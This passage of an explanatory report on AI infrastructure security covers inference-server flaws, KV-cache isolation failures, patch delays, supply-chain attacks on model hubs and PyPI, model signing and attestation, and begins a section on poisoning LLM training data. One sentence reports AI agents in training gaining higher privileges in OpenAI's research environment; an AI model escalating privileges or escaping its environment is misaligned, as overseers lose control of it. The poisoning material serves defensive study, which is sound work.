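| Corrupted state or broken isolation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The confirmed column does add up to 10, so the two findings missing from the table are presumably unconfirmed ones.

One of the slowdowns let a single customer nearly stop a vLLM server for everybody else. In the experiment, eight clients sent ordinary requests while a ninth repeatedly sent one type of valid request, never more than one at a time. Before the interference, the ordinary clients waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues put the increase at 1,361-fold, although their medians imply about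 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the damage because they leave out the requests that got nothing. The server didn't crash or report an error, and the delays returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

A trace of the operating system showed that it kept suspending the vLLM process that hands out work for all users, while the accelerator sat idle part of the time. Requests were therefore not just waiting behind one that needed a lot of computation. vLLM's scheduler can share the accelerator fairly, but only when this process is running.

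GRIEF also crashed SGLang after about two minutes of fuzzing. The crash involved adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model for different customers. When memory was short, a particular mixture of requests made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from those SGLang had loaded. The server kept answering other requests normally for a while before shutting down, so its logs gave little hint of the cause. OSV's *CVE-2026-10300*, which appears to describe this crash, lists its severity as 2.9 out of 10 and its exploitation as difficult. This seems to understate the risk, since the saved trace crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds, usually at the first attempt.

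### Contamination through the KV cache

In GRIEF's most worrying findings, one user's request changes another user's answer. A server deliberately shares cached data between requests that begin with the same text, such as a chatbot's standard instructions. It divides the cache into blocks and identifies each block by a hash of the text it came from. Users therefore stay isolated from each other only if the server always matches the right block to the right request.

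This can fail in at least two ways. In one, two different texts have the same hash. Python 3.12 made one of the values that vLLM hashes predictable, which gave an attacker a better chance of constructing such a pair and making the server use a cache that came from different content. The vLLM code change *Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching* (russellb, 2025) made this harder.

The other is a timing error. In March 2026 another contributor, AbhiOnGithub, described a possible case in vLLM in which the server finds a useful cached block for one request but doesn't reserve it immediately. It then gives the block to a second request, which overwrites it, and the first request reads the second one's data as if it were its own. The proposed repair reserves the block as soon as the server finds it, but according to an automated review, a badly timed cancellation could leave blocks reserved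 but unused. vLLM had not merged the proposal by June.

Zhao and colleagues used school mathematics problems, which have known answers, to study the effects of one suspected cache failure in vLLM. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that GRIEF had found to cause trouble, with ten trials of each. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. Alongside the troublesome request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The text was fluent and neatly formatted, so a user would have had no reason to suspect the server. In other corrupted answers, the model repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space, or gave a wrong answer first and then worked out the right one.

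It is less clear that another user's data caused this. The paper's introduction to the case says the model copied a wrong value from another request. But when the researchers replaced the troublesome request's text with unrelated text, including a long string of digits, the corrupted answer stayed exactly the same. An attacker therefore couldn't choose what the victim would read, and the experiment showed no sign of text leaking from one user to another. The original bug report, *Submit #801297* (Zyz3366, 2026), made the stronger claim that one user's conversation could appear word for word in another's response.

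VulDB, a private vulnerability database, assigned CVE-2026-7141 in April 2026, but its August update, reproduced by GCVE (2026), marks the flaw as disputed. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the proposed patch didn't fix the problem, and a third party suggested that there may be no flaw. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive. These groups can have different shapes, and different shapes can use calculation routines that round differently.

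The evidence is mixed on whether contamination or rounding caused the wrong answers. GRIEF's replay rule is meant to filter out rounding differences, and answers stayed correct when the victim ran alongside a normal request. But the normal request may have produced a batch of a different shape from the troublesome one. Rounding would also explain quite well why the text of the troublesome request made no difference, because a batch's shape depends on the length and timing of requests, not their content. An obvious test would be to repeat the experiment with vLLM's batch-independent setting turned on. Until somebody reports such a test, this case is weak evidence of contamination, even though the paper counts all seven of its isolation findings as confirmed. OSV lists every vLLM release up to 0.19.0 as affected, so version scanners that rely on the entry may flag all of them.

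Other isolation failures in vLLM are better established, although they involve the accelerator's memory rather than the KV cache. *CVE-2026-73558*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, describes an arithmetic overflow that could make the server read another user's input from the same batch. One user could then receive part or all of another's result. vLLM fixed the overflow in version 0.27.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923* describes a routine for unpacking compressed weights that filled only part of the memory allocated for its output. The rest kept its previous contents, possibly including data from other users' requests.

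### Are the flaws really conventional?

GRIEF's results complicate the conclusion that Shifat and colleagues drew from GitHub's advisories, that AI software mostly has conventional weaknesses. Advisories record only the flaws people have looked for. Researchers know how to search for unsafe deserialisation and command injection, and have many tools for it, so these flaws are common in the databases. Far fewer people have tested what happens when dozens of valid requests overlap in unusual ways. GRIEF was the first to do so systematically, and it found more than a dozen apparent problems in two popular servers within short testing campaigns. A search for dangerous functions would probably have missed most of them.

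Still, the conclusion holds up fairly well for coding mistakes alone. OSV classifies the disputed vLLM flaw as use of an uninitialised resource and the SGLang crash as a reachable assertion, a built-in sanity check that an outsider can make fail. Programmers have made both mistakes, and arithmetic overflows too, for decades. Their effects are newer. Many strangers share one model's memory and computing time, so a small bookkeeping error can give somebody a plausible wrong answer or another customer's text. A developer who chose what to test by counting CWE labels would have little reason to test for those effects.

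GRIEF's results are just as selective. It ran on only two inference servers, mostly with one small model, and its checks cover crashes, delays, the cache and changes in output. Those checks aren't suited to finding some conventional flaws that CERT/CC has described in SGLang, including another unsafe use of pickle when the server loads new weights and a status page that could reveal secret keys. To find both kinds of flaw, developers need to inspect the code as well as fuzz the running server.

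An unsafe loader is also easier for a developer to confirm than a fault that depends on timing, because the report can point to a line of code and include a short test. To confirm a timing fault, the developer needs the exact trace and often similar hardware, and may still conclude, as in the vLLM dispute, that the server is working normally.

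## How soon are flaws repaired once they are known?

Writing a fix for a known flaw is often quick, but installing it on every affected machine can take a year or more. Between April and July 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) tested clusters from 25 companies that rent out accelerators. At several companies, the testers could still escape from a container through CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. All the software on one cluster was more than two years out of date.

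### From a private report to a running machine

A repair usually goes through five stages, and different people are responsible for each.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, ideally with an example that triggers it. Both sides then keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. Ninety days is standard.
2. The maintainers reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a repair. This takes longer if they are volunteers or have a long queue of reports.
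3. The maintainers release a new version. If they still support older versions, they also have to copy the repair into those, which is called backporting.
4. The finder or the maintainers publish a notice with a CVE, and vulnerability databases and version scanners pick it up. Nanos and colleagues put the time needed to assign and publish a CVE at a week or more.
5. Each operator works out which machines run the affected version, tests the new one, installs it and restarts the program.

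Maintainers sometimes miss part of the third stage. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where a repair is in a project's main code but not in a released version. Such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now easy. That presumably helps attackers too, because the repair in the main code shows them what to look for in the release.

### Four cases from 2026

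LMCache stores and shares KV caches for inference servers such as vLLM. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-105192, before a fix existed, and rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes a familiar cause, an unauthenticated ZeroMQ connection that unpickles messages. The flaw had been in every release for a year. JFrog advised operators to keep the connection on the local machine or a trusted network, but warned that a firewall doesn't remove the risk, because any machine that can still connect can run code. Its notice gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked them.

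OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that a repaired version, 0.5.6, was available by 16 October. This version replaces pickle with a data-only format, and its official container no longer runs with full administrator privileges. The developers also changed their example deployments. The shared cache server accepted only local connections by default, but the example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, had opened it to every network.

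A GitHub user had posted six more LMCache reports publicly on 6 October without first reporting them privately. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four other CVEs from the following day that appear to match some of these reports. The most serious CVE, rated 9.3, let anyone who could reach a management service run commands on the server.

The maintainers of llama.cpp released a repair, build b12658, on 24 November, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-137567, also rated 9.8. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the flaw is in an optional server that spreads a model over several machines and has no built-in authentication. Nobody had reported an attack. Operators who install new builds automatically were protected from it before the disclosure. Until then, the others had no particular reason to hurry,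 although an attacker could already study the repair in the public code.

llama.cpp's documentation had long called this server "fragile and insecure" and told users to keep it off open networks. Faisal reports that the flaw was the third critical one in the component in about five weeks. An earlier one stayed out of the public databases for longer. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved a CVE on 7 April and published it on 21 August, 136 days later. A reservation date gives only a rough idea of when the maintainers learned of a flaw.

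NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes the temperature, workload and errors of accelerators for staff to monitor. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at Lava found that attackers could crash it without logging in, by sending many simultaneous requests to its debugging pages. The researchers first blamed operators for leaving those pages open, but then reproduced the problem in NVIDIA's unmodified official container. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists a severity of 8.2 and shows that the CVE identifier was reserved on 19 May and the record was published on 28 July, 70 days later. A crash keeps operators from seeing that hardware is failing, but doesn't by itself give an attacker the model.

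LiteLLM is an AI gateway that connects applications to more than 100 model providers and can store an organisation's keys for all of them. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a flaw that let someone with an invalid login token open a session and use the tools connected to the gateway, and another that let administrators run code on the server. Patches were available when Wiz published the research on 9 September, but attackers were already using the first flaw. Wiz had seen them use it on its honeypots (decoy servers that attract intruders), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

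On 13 October the security company Check Point published two more LiteLLM flaws, already fixed in version 1.83.9, that anyone with an account could use to take over the gateway. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Check Point told operators to replace their stored provider keys if they saw any sign of unauthorised access from before they patched, because updating does not invalidate a copied key. On 26 November VulnCheck listed another LiteLLM flaw as exploited. *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (Torres, 2026) recommends version 1.88.6 or one of several later fixed releases, so an operator who had stopped at 1.83.9 in October probably had to update again.

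### How many AI servers can strangers reach?

Lava's scan is the most informative recent count, because DCGM Exporter reveals the hardware behind each address. The researchers searched the internet four times between March and May 2026 and read the data each exporter published. None of the servers required a login. More than 2,000 servers reported over 12,000 different accelerators, worth an estimated $100 million and belonging to nearly 300 organisations. The United States had 44% of the accelerators, followed by Romania and China.

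The total covers all four scans, so fewer servers may have been open at any one time. Meta used more accelerators than that total for a single training run of Llama 3.1. The hardware ranged from B300s, among NVIDIA's most powerful chips, to gaming cards, and the scan couldn't show what each machine was doing. About a quarter of the servers offered the debugging pages, so only hundreds were open to the crash. Strangers who could read a server's temperature couldn't necessarily reach its model. The scan also missed servers that don't run this tool or don't expose it publicly.

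The network address doesn't always show who has to fix the problem. Lava found 71 of the exporters at the cloud company Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had installed all of them. Voltage Park's security team contacted those customers.

AMD disclosed a flaw in its monitoring tool that could let a stranger change an accelerator's configuration. It argued that the practical risk is much lower than the severity suggests, because modern data centres typically restrict network access. Lava's results show that many operators of similar tools don't restrict it, although AMD may be right about most data centres.

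Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no login. On these gateways, an attacker without an administrator's account could exploit the flaw that was meant to require one. Installing a patch doesn't necessarily replace a default key, so some of these gateways may have stayed open after an update.

### Searching for flaws in bulk

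AI companies now run large programmes to find flaws, including in the operating systems and libraries that AI infrastructure shares with other software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they can search their own code. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Partners can repair their own products without announcing it, so outsiders can't calculate a repair rate for this part of the project.

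Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes the results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
| Findings checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Share of checked findings judged valid | 94.2% |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Findings repaired by maintainers | 629 |

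VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs rather than 629 and calls the result a staggering failure. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also uses the lower figure. Cornelißen traces the difference to Anthropic's records, in which 217 findings have the status "fixed". The figure of 629 includes repairs that maintainers released without answering the report.

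The repair rate depends even more on the choice of denominator. The 217 repairs are 0.6% of all findings, but the 629 are 12% of those reported to maintainers. The second measure is fairer because maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. Many of the reports were also new. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 2,096 reported findings in early September. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers had had more than half of the 5,087 for less than two months.

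The 94.2% figure also calls for caution, because outside companies checked only about a sixth of the findings, and Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it is a duplicate or maintainers decline to fix it. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report some findings it has confirmed.

Since 8 October, open-source projects have been able to sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner and choose to receive reports that no human has checked. Nearly 5,000 such reports have gone out. This saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves the checking to maintainers. Maintainers' experiences differ widely. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Disagreement over severity is not limited to curl. VulnCheck cites an analysis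 in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

By contrast, *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a batch of 372 reports with no false positives. pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, mostly alone and as a hobby. With two weeks of paid time from an employer and help from AI coding agents, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. The patches Anthropic included with the reports often treated a symptom, ignored the program's design or left similar bugs nearby. Searching for those similar bugs, much as InfraScope does, expanded the list to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates.

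Larger teams can take on more of this work. Firefox 150, released in April, contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos found. Pancake describes the fixes as roughly two months of work by more than 100 developers.

### Does AI discovery favour defenders?

The optimistic view is that defenders can find and remove long-standing flaws in their own code before attackers find them. Nanos and colleagues cite Google's Chrome team, which used AI agents to find and repair bugs, including a 13-year-old one that let code escape the browser's sandbox. There is also little sign so far that attackers are using the flaws these programmes publish. VulnCheck has tracked 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. This count excludes flaws attackers found with their own AI tools and attacks nobody noticed.

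Pessimists think that keeping a flaw secret no longer gives people much time to repair it. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, argues that a bug found by AI is hardly secret, because other people with similar models can find it too. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, which fits his argument, although such a sudden jump may partly reflect a late update of the records. People were also finding the same bugs independently without such programmes. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* credits three separate parties with reporting one vLLM flaw.

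Attackers can also work from public clues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so projects need to release repairs faster. Nanos and colleagues needed only an afternoon, with AI help, to build an attack from one customer's account to another's on a badly maintained cluster. They also report that AI agents OpenAI was training gained higher privileges in its research environment in July, partly through a Linux flaw that was already public. Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, which stores software packages, within days of its disclosure. Attackers sometimes moved that quickly before AI too, so this case alone is weak evidence that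 AI is making them faster.

Counts of published flaws (CVEs) don't settle the question either. Nanos and colleagues found no clear increase in CVEs for NVIDIA's driver, PyTorch, Kubernetes or Docker, but they did find a significant rise among Glasswing members and growth in CVEs for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software. The growth could just come from more code and more users. They also ran many tests that showed no effect, so a few positive results might be due to chance.

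On this evidence, using AI to find flaws helps most where developers can check and repair them as fast as the models find them, and where updates install automatically, as they do for most browser users. Volunteer projects often cannot check and repair flaws that quickly, and training clusters usually do not update automatically.

### Why operators postpone patches

Nanos and colleagues tested accelerator clouds and found that only a handful automatically watched for new security notices. Most relied on a fixed patching cycle of a month or longer. Some of the delay is due to neglect, but operators of training clusters also have practical reasons to wait.

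Stopping one machine in a large training run usually holds up the rest, which need its gradients at every step. Replacing an accelerator's driver requires stopping every program that uses the accelerator, and often restarting the machine. If a run on 16,000 accelerators pauses for two hours, it loses 32,000 accelerator-hours, plus any work done since the last checkpoint.

The new driver also has to work with the communication library, the framework and the developer's own code, and incompatible versions were a common cause of the inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues studied. An update can also change how calculations round, which gives the team one more possible cause to investigate if training becomes unstable. Many teams would rather keep the same versions until the run ends, which may be months away.

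Hardware failures force large runs to restart anyway, so avoiding interruptions is a weaker reason to delay a patch than it seems. An operator can test the patch on a few spare machines, prepare it for the others and install it when the run next stops. If the stop is planned, the operator can save a checkpoint just before it and lose almost no completed work.

Inference servers are easier to update because several usually run copies of the same model. In a rolling update, the operator stops sending new requests to one server, lets it finish its current ones, updates and tests it, then moves on to the next. This requires spare capacity, and the old and new versions have to work together. LMCache 0.5.6 changed its message format, so an operator may have to update a cache server and all its connected inference servers at the same time.

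Until a patch is in place, isolation can limit the damage. When Nanos and colleagues escaped from containers at several providers, they reached only the virtual machine around the container, which they didn't try to escape. They recommend that cloud companies join NVIDIA's embargo programme, which gives members details of flaws before publication so that they can prepare.

Secure defaults also protect operators who never read security notices. For the vLLM flaw that three parties reported, the developers limited the vulnerable connection to the operator's configured private network. LMCache's new examples accept only local connections, but operators who started from the old Kubernetes file still have to edit their copies by hand.

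## How can anyone tell that training data and model files are what they should be?

A fully patched server will still load a poisoned dataset or a swapped model, so developers also have to check the files. Hashes show whether a file has changed and signatures show who approved it, but developers need other checks to find out whether its content is harmful.

### A signed list of hashes

Suppose a developer buys a dataset that consists of 4,000 files. The supplier computes a hash of each file with SHA-256, a standard function whose result is always 32 bytes long. The hashes take up only 128 kilobytes in total, however large the files are. The supplier signs the list of hashes with a private key and sends the list, the signature and the files. The developer then does three things:

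1. Verify the signature on the list with the supplier's public key.
2. Recompute the hash of every file and compare it with the list.
3. Reject the delivery if a file is missing or if there is a file that isn't on the list.

If an intruder changes one word in file 2,317, its hash no longer matches the one in the list, and the developer knows which file to download again. If the intruder also replaces the hash in the list, the list's signature no longer verifies, and making a new signature requires the supplier's key. An unsigned hash gives much less protection when it is stored on the same server as the file, since anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash.

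Suppose that file 9 already contained poisoned documents when the supplier computed the hashes. Every check will succeed, both on the day of delivery and afterwards. The signature is still useful later, because it ties the supplier to that exact file.

Ordinary hashing runs through a file from start to finish, which is slow for large models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with about 1.6 billion weights, can take 26 seconds. One faster method is a Merkle tree, in which the program hashes many pieces of the file at once, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. With 4,096 pieces there are 12 rounds of pairing, and if one piece changes, the program has to redo only the 12 hashes above it. The Sentry system does this hashing on the accelerator while the files load, and was up to 269 times faster for models than a version on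 an ordinary processor.

A check can't detect changes made after a file is hashed, so files have to be checked repeatedly, which makes speed important. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking files before every use, citing an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the Chinese technology company.

### Model signing in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this design into a standard for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher makes one signature file that lists every file in the release with its hash. The list can include the weights, the settings, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and datasets. One signature covers the whole list. Because the signature is in a separate file, the publisher doesn't have to repackage anything.

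Publishers can sign with a key or certificate they already have, or use Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to the signature and records it in a public log. The publisher then doesn't have to guard a long-lived key, but someone who takes over the account can presumably sign as the publisher.

Several large companies have adopted the standard. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports its integration into NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and Google's Kaggle, and IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) notes that NVIDIA signs its catalogue models, but operators still have to verify the signatures by hand when a server downloads a model. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for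 KServe, a widely used program for serving models, and KServe's developers were reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

Hashing a large model file adds little delay if it is done during the download. Kliukovkin measured this with a 140-gigabyte file that took about 37 minutes to download. Hashing the file afterwards in a separate pass brought the total to 57 minutes, but hashing each part as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Verifying the signature takes further time, which Kliukovkin didn't measure, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

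A valid signature can also belong to the wrong model. An attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version with known faults, or a different model from the same company, and the company's signature will still be genuine. So the operator has to specify either the signer, model and version, or the exact hash. The server also must not start without a signature, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature.

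Some publishers sign only the weights. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), this leaves templates and settings files open to tampering, and publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole release.

### A fake model from OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attackers had copied nearly all of OpenAI's description of the model and added an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training output and fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The function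 that fetched the program had a name suggesting that it checked the files' integrity.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown and probably far smaller than the download count. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious script, several of them named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake repository, and HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored there.

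Nobody had altered OpenAI's own files, so a hash list supplied with the fake would have matched. A signature would have exposed the fake only if OpenAI had signed the real model and the user had required OpenAI's signature, because attackers can sign their own files. A safe format for the weights wouldn't have helped, because the malicious code was in a separate script. Users had to notice that the account wasn't OpenAI's, and the high ranking made that less likely.

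### A genuine package with malicious code

The attack on LiteLLM, the AI gateway, was harder to notice because it came through the official channel. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, they uploaded the packages at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours later. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, reports over 95 million downloads of LiteLLM a month. At an even rate that would be nearly 400,000 in three hours, although many of those would have been of older versions. The malicious code searched for login keys, cloud credentials and the settings files where developers often keep passwords, and it could spread through a Kubernetes cluster.

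VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that LiteLLM's maintainer, Berri AI, traced the breach to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran as part of its build process. The group behind the breach had compromised Trivy five days earlier, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The security company Integrity360 adds that the attackers published the malicious packages with a stolen PyPI token. The attack was discovered partly by luck, because a mistake in the malicious code made it launch copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's machine, about an hour after the first upload.

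The malicious LiteLLM packages would have matched PyPI's hashes, and they came from the right project. Comparing them with the source code could have exposed them. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* says the malicious code was in the published packages but not in LiteLLM's public repository. Some projects make such comparisons possible with reproducible builds, which let anyone build the same source and get identical bytes.

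Another option is a signed record of which source and build process produced a package. in-toto is a format for these records, and SLSA defines levels for grading how rigorous the process is. The record is less reliable if attackers control the build process that writes it.

Users can also name an exact version and its hash in their installation files. Those who had done so with an earlier LiteLLM release wouldn't have received the malicious ones, but they don't receive security patches automatically either. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have avoided this attack, but it would also delay fixes for real vulnerabilities by a day.

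### The copy that people actually run

People who run models on their own computers often use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Usually somebody other than the model's developer makes this copy, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that only shows who made it, and a dishonest person could alter the model before signing.

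The obvious way to check a converted model file is for someone else to repeat the conversion from the original weights and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. None of the 198 with a suitable file recorded enough about the conversion to meet the researchers' conditions for repeating it, although the original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148.

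All 198 lacked a record of the environment, such as compiler settings and processor type. GGUF has no field for this, so a score of zero was nearly inevitable. The environment matters because processors differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add, which can change the stored weights.

Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories. With the published information alone, only one of eight files matched on a standard Intel-type processor. After they supplied the missing settings, seven matched exactly. One compiler option made the two kinds of processor they tested give the same result, without a measurable loss of quality. The check therefore seems practical for recent files if converters publish a few more details. It doesn't protect against an original model designed to behave badly only after quantisation, because an honest conversion would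 reproduce that behaviour too.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. The AI version, an AIBOM, is a machine-readable file that can list a model's version, licence, training data and base model (the existing model it was built from). If a company learns that a dataset contains poisoned data, it could search its AIBOMs for every model that used that dataset.

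Most public models don't come with enough information to check their training data and files. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. Even that overstates how complete they were, because 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that were filled in for every model. The section on datasets, limitations and safety was on average only 19.5% complete. About 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset, and just 211 had a meaningful description of the model.

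Less popular models probably have even poorer documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million Hugging Face models, with no minimum number of downloads. Only 7.1% had a declared training dataset, and 29.6% had a declared base model.

The two studies measure how much publishers disclose, but the disclosures may be wrong. A dataset's name doesn't identify which version the developer used unless a hash accompanies it. Signing an AIBOM would show who made the claims in it, but not whether they are true.

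### Evidence from trusted hardware

PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), produces evidence that doesn't depend on the publisher's word. It runs training and other operations on Intel and NVIDIA hardware that supports attestation. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) works roughly as follows.

1. Someone requests the operation and supplies a challenge, a fresh value that prevents the machine's owner from reusing an old report.
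2. PAL\*M hashes the model, dataset and settings as it loads them into protected memory.
3. It fine-tunes the model and hashes the result.
4. The processor signs a report that covers the hashes, the challenge and the software that ran. The report also includes evidence that the accelerator is genuine and correctly configured.

A customer or regulator can conclude from the report that a model came from fine-tuning a specific earlier model on a specific dataset. They don't need to see the dataset. Several reports can form a chain that covers, for example, preparing the data, training the model and using it to answer a question.

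A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could change a record after PAL\*M had checked it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training programs read records in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M instead treats each record's hash as a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so the result is the same in any order.

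For example, let the prime be 11 and the hashes of three records be 5, 7 and 3. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. If somebody alters the second record and its hash becomes 4, the product is 60 and the remainder is 5. The real prime is 2,048 bits long, so a change is extremely unlikely to go unnoticed. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so the check can detect whether someone has swapped two records on the disk.

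The cost depends mainly on how much other work the machine does per record. These are the results with datasets on disk:

| Operation | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
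| Answering a single query with Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Answering 50 queries in chat sessions | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages, such as 66% for the single query, because they divide the extra time by the total that includes it. Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds in every case, which is short compared with training on it but long compared with simple data preparation. For a single query, hashing the model takes up nearly all the extra time. The times without PAL\*M were also measured on a machine in confidential mode, so the table leaves out any time that mode adds.

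PAL\*M could also help with quantised copies. Attesting a conversion of Llama 3.1 8B made it take about 5% longer, and a user could then rely on the attestation report instead of repeating the conversion.

PAL\*M's evidence is reliable only if Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware protections work correctly, which Chantasantitam and colleagues assume. They also exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing. They checked the attestation protocol with an automated prover, but that proof rests on the same assumptions. Their training test used a model with only 124 million weights, and they leave training spread over many machines to future work, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a run on thousands of accelerators. PAL\*M also doesn't detect poisoned data, so it can correctly attest that a model was trained on a particular dataset even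 if that dataset was poisoned.

### How much poison does an attacker need?

Hashes, signatures and attestation all leave poisoned data in place, so the danger depends partly on how much of it an attacker has to plant. Researchers used to measure that amount as a percentage of the training data. An earlier study poisoned 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of documents matters more than the percentage. The work came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

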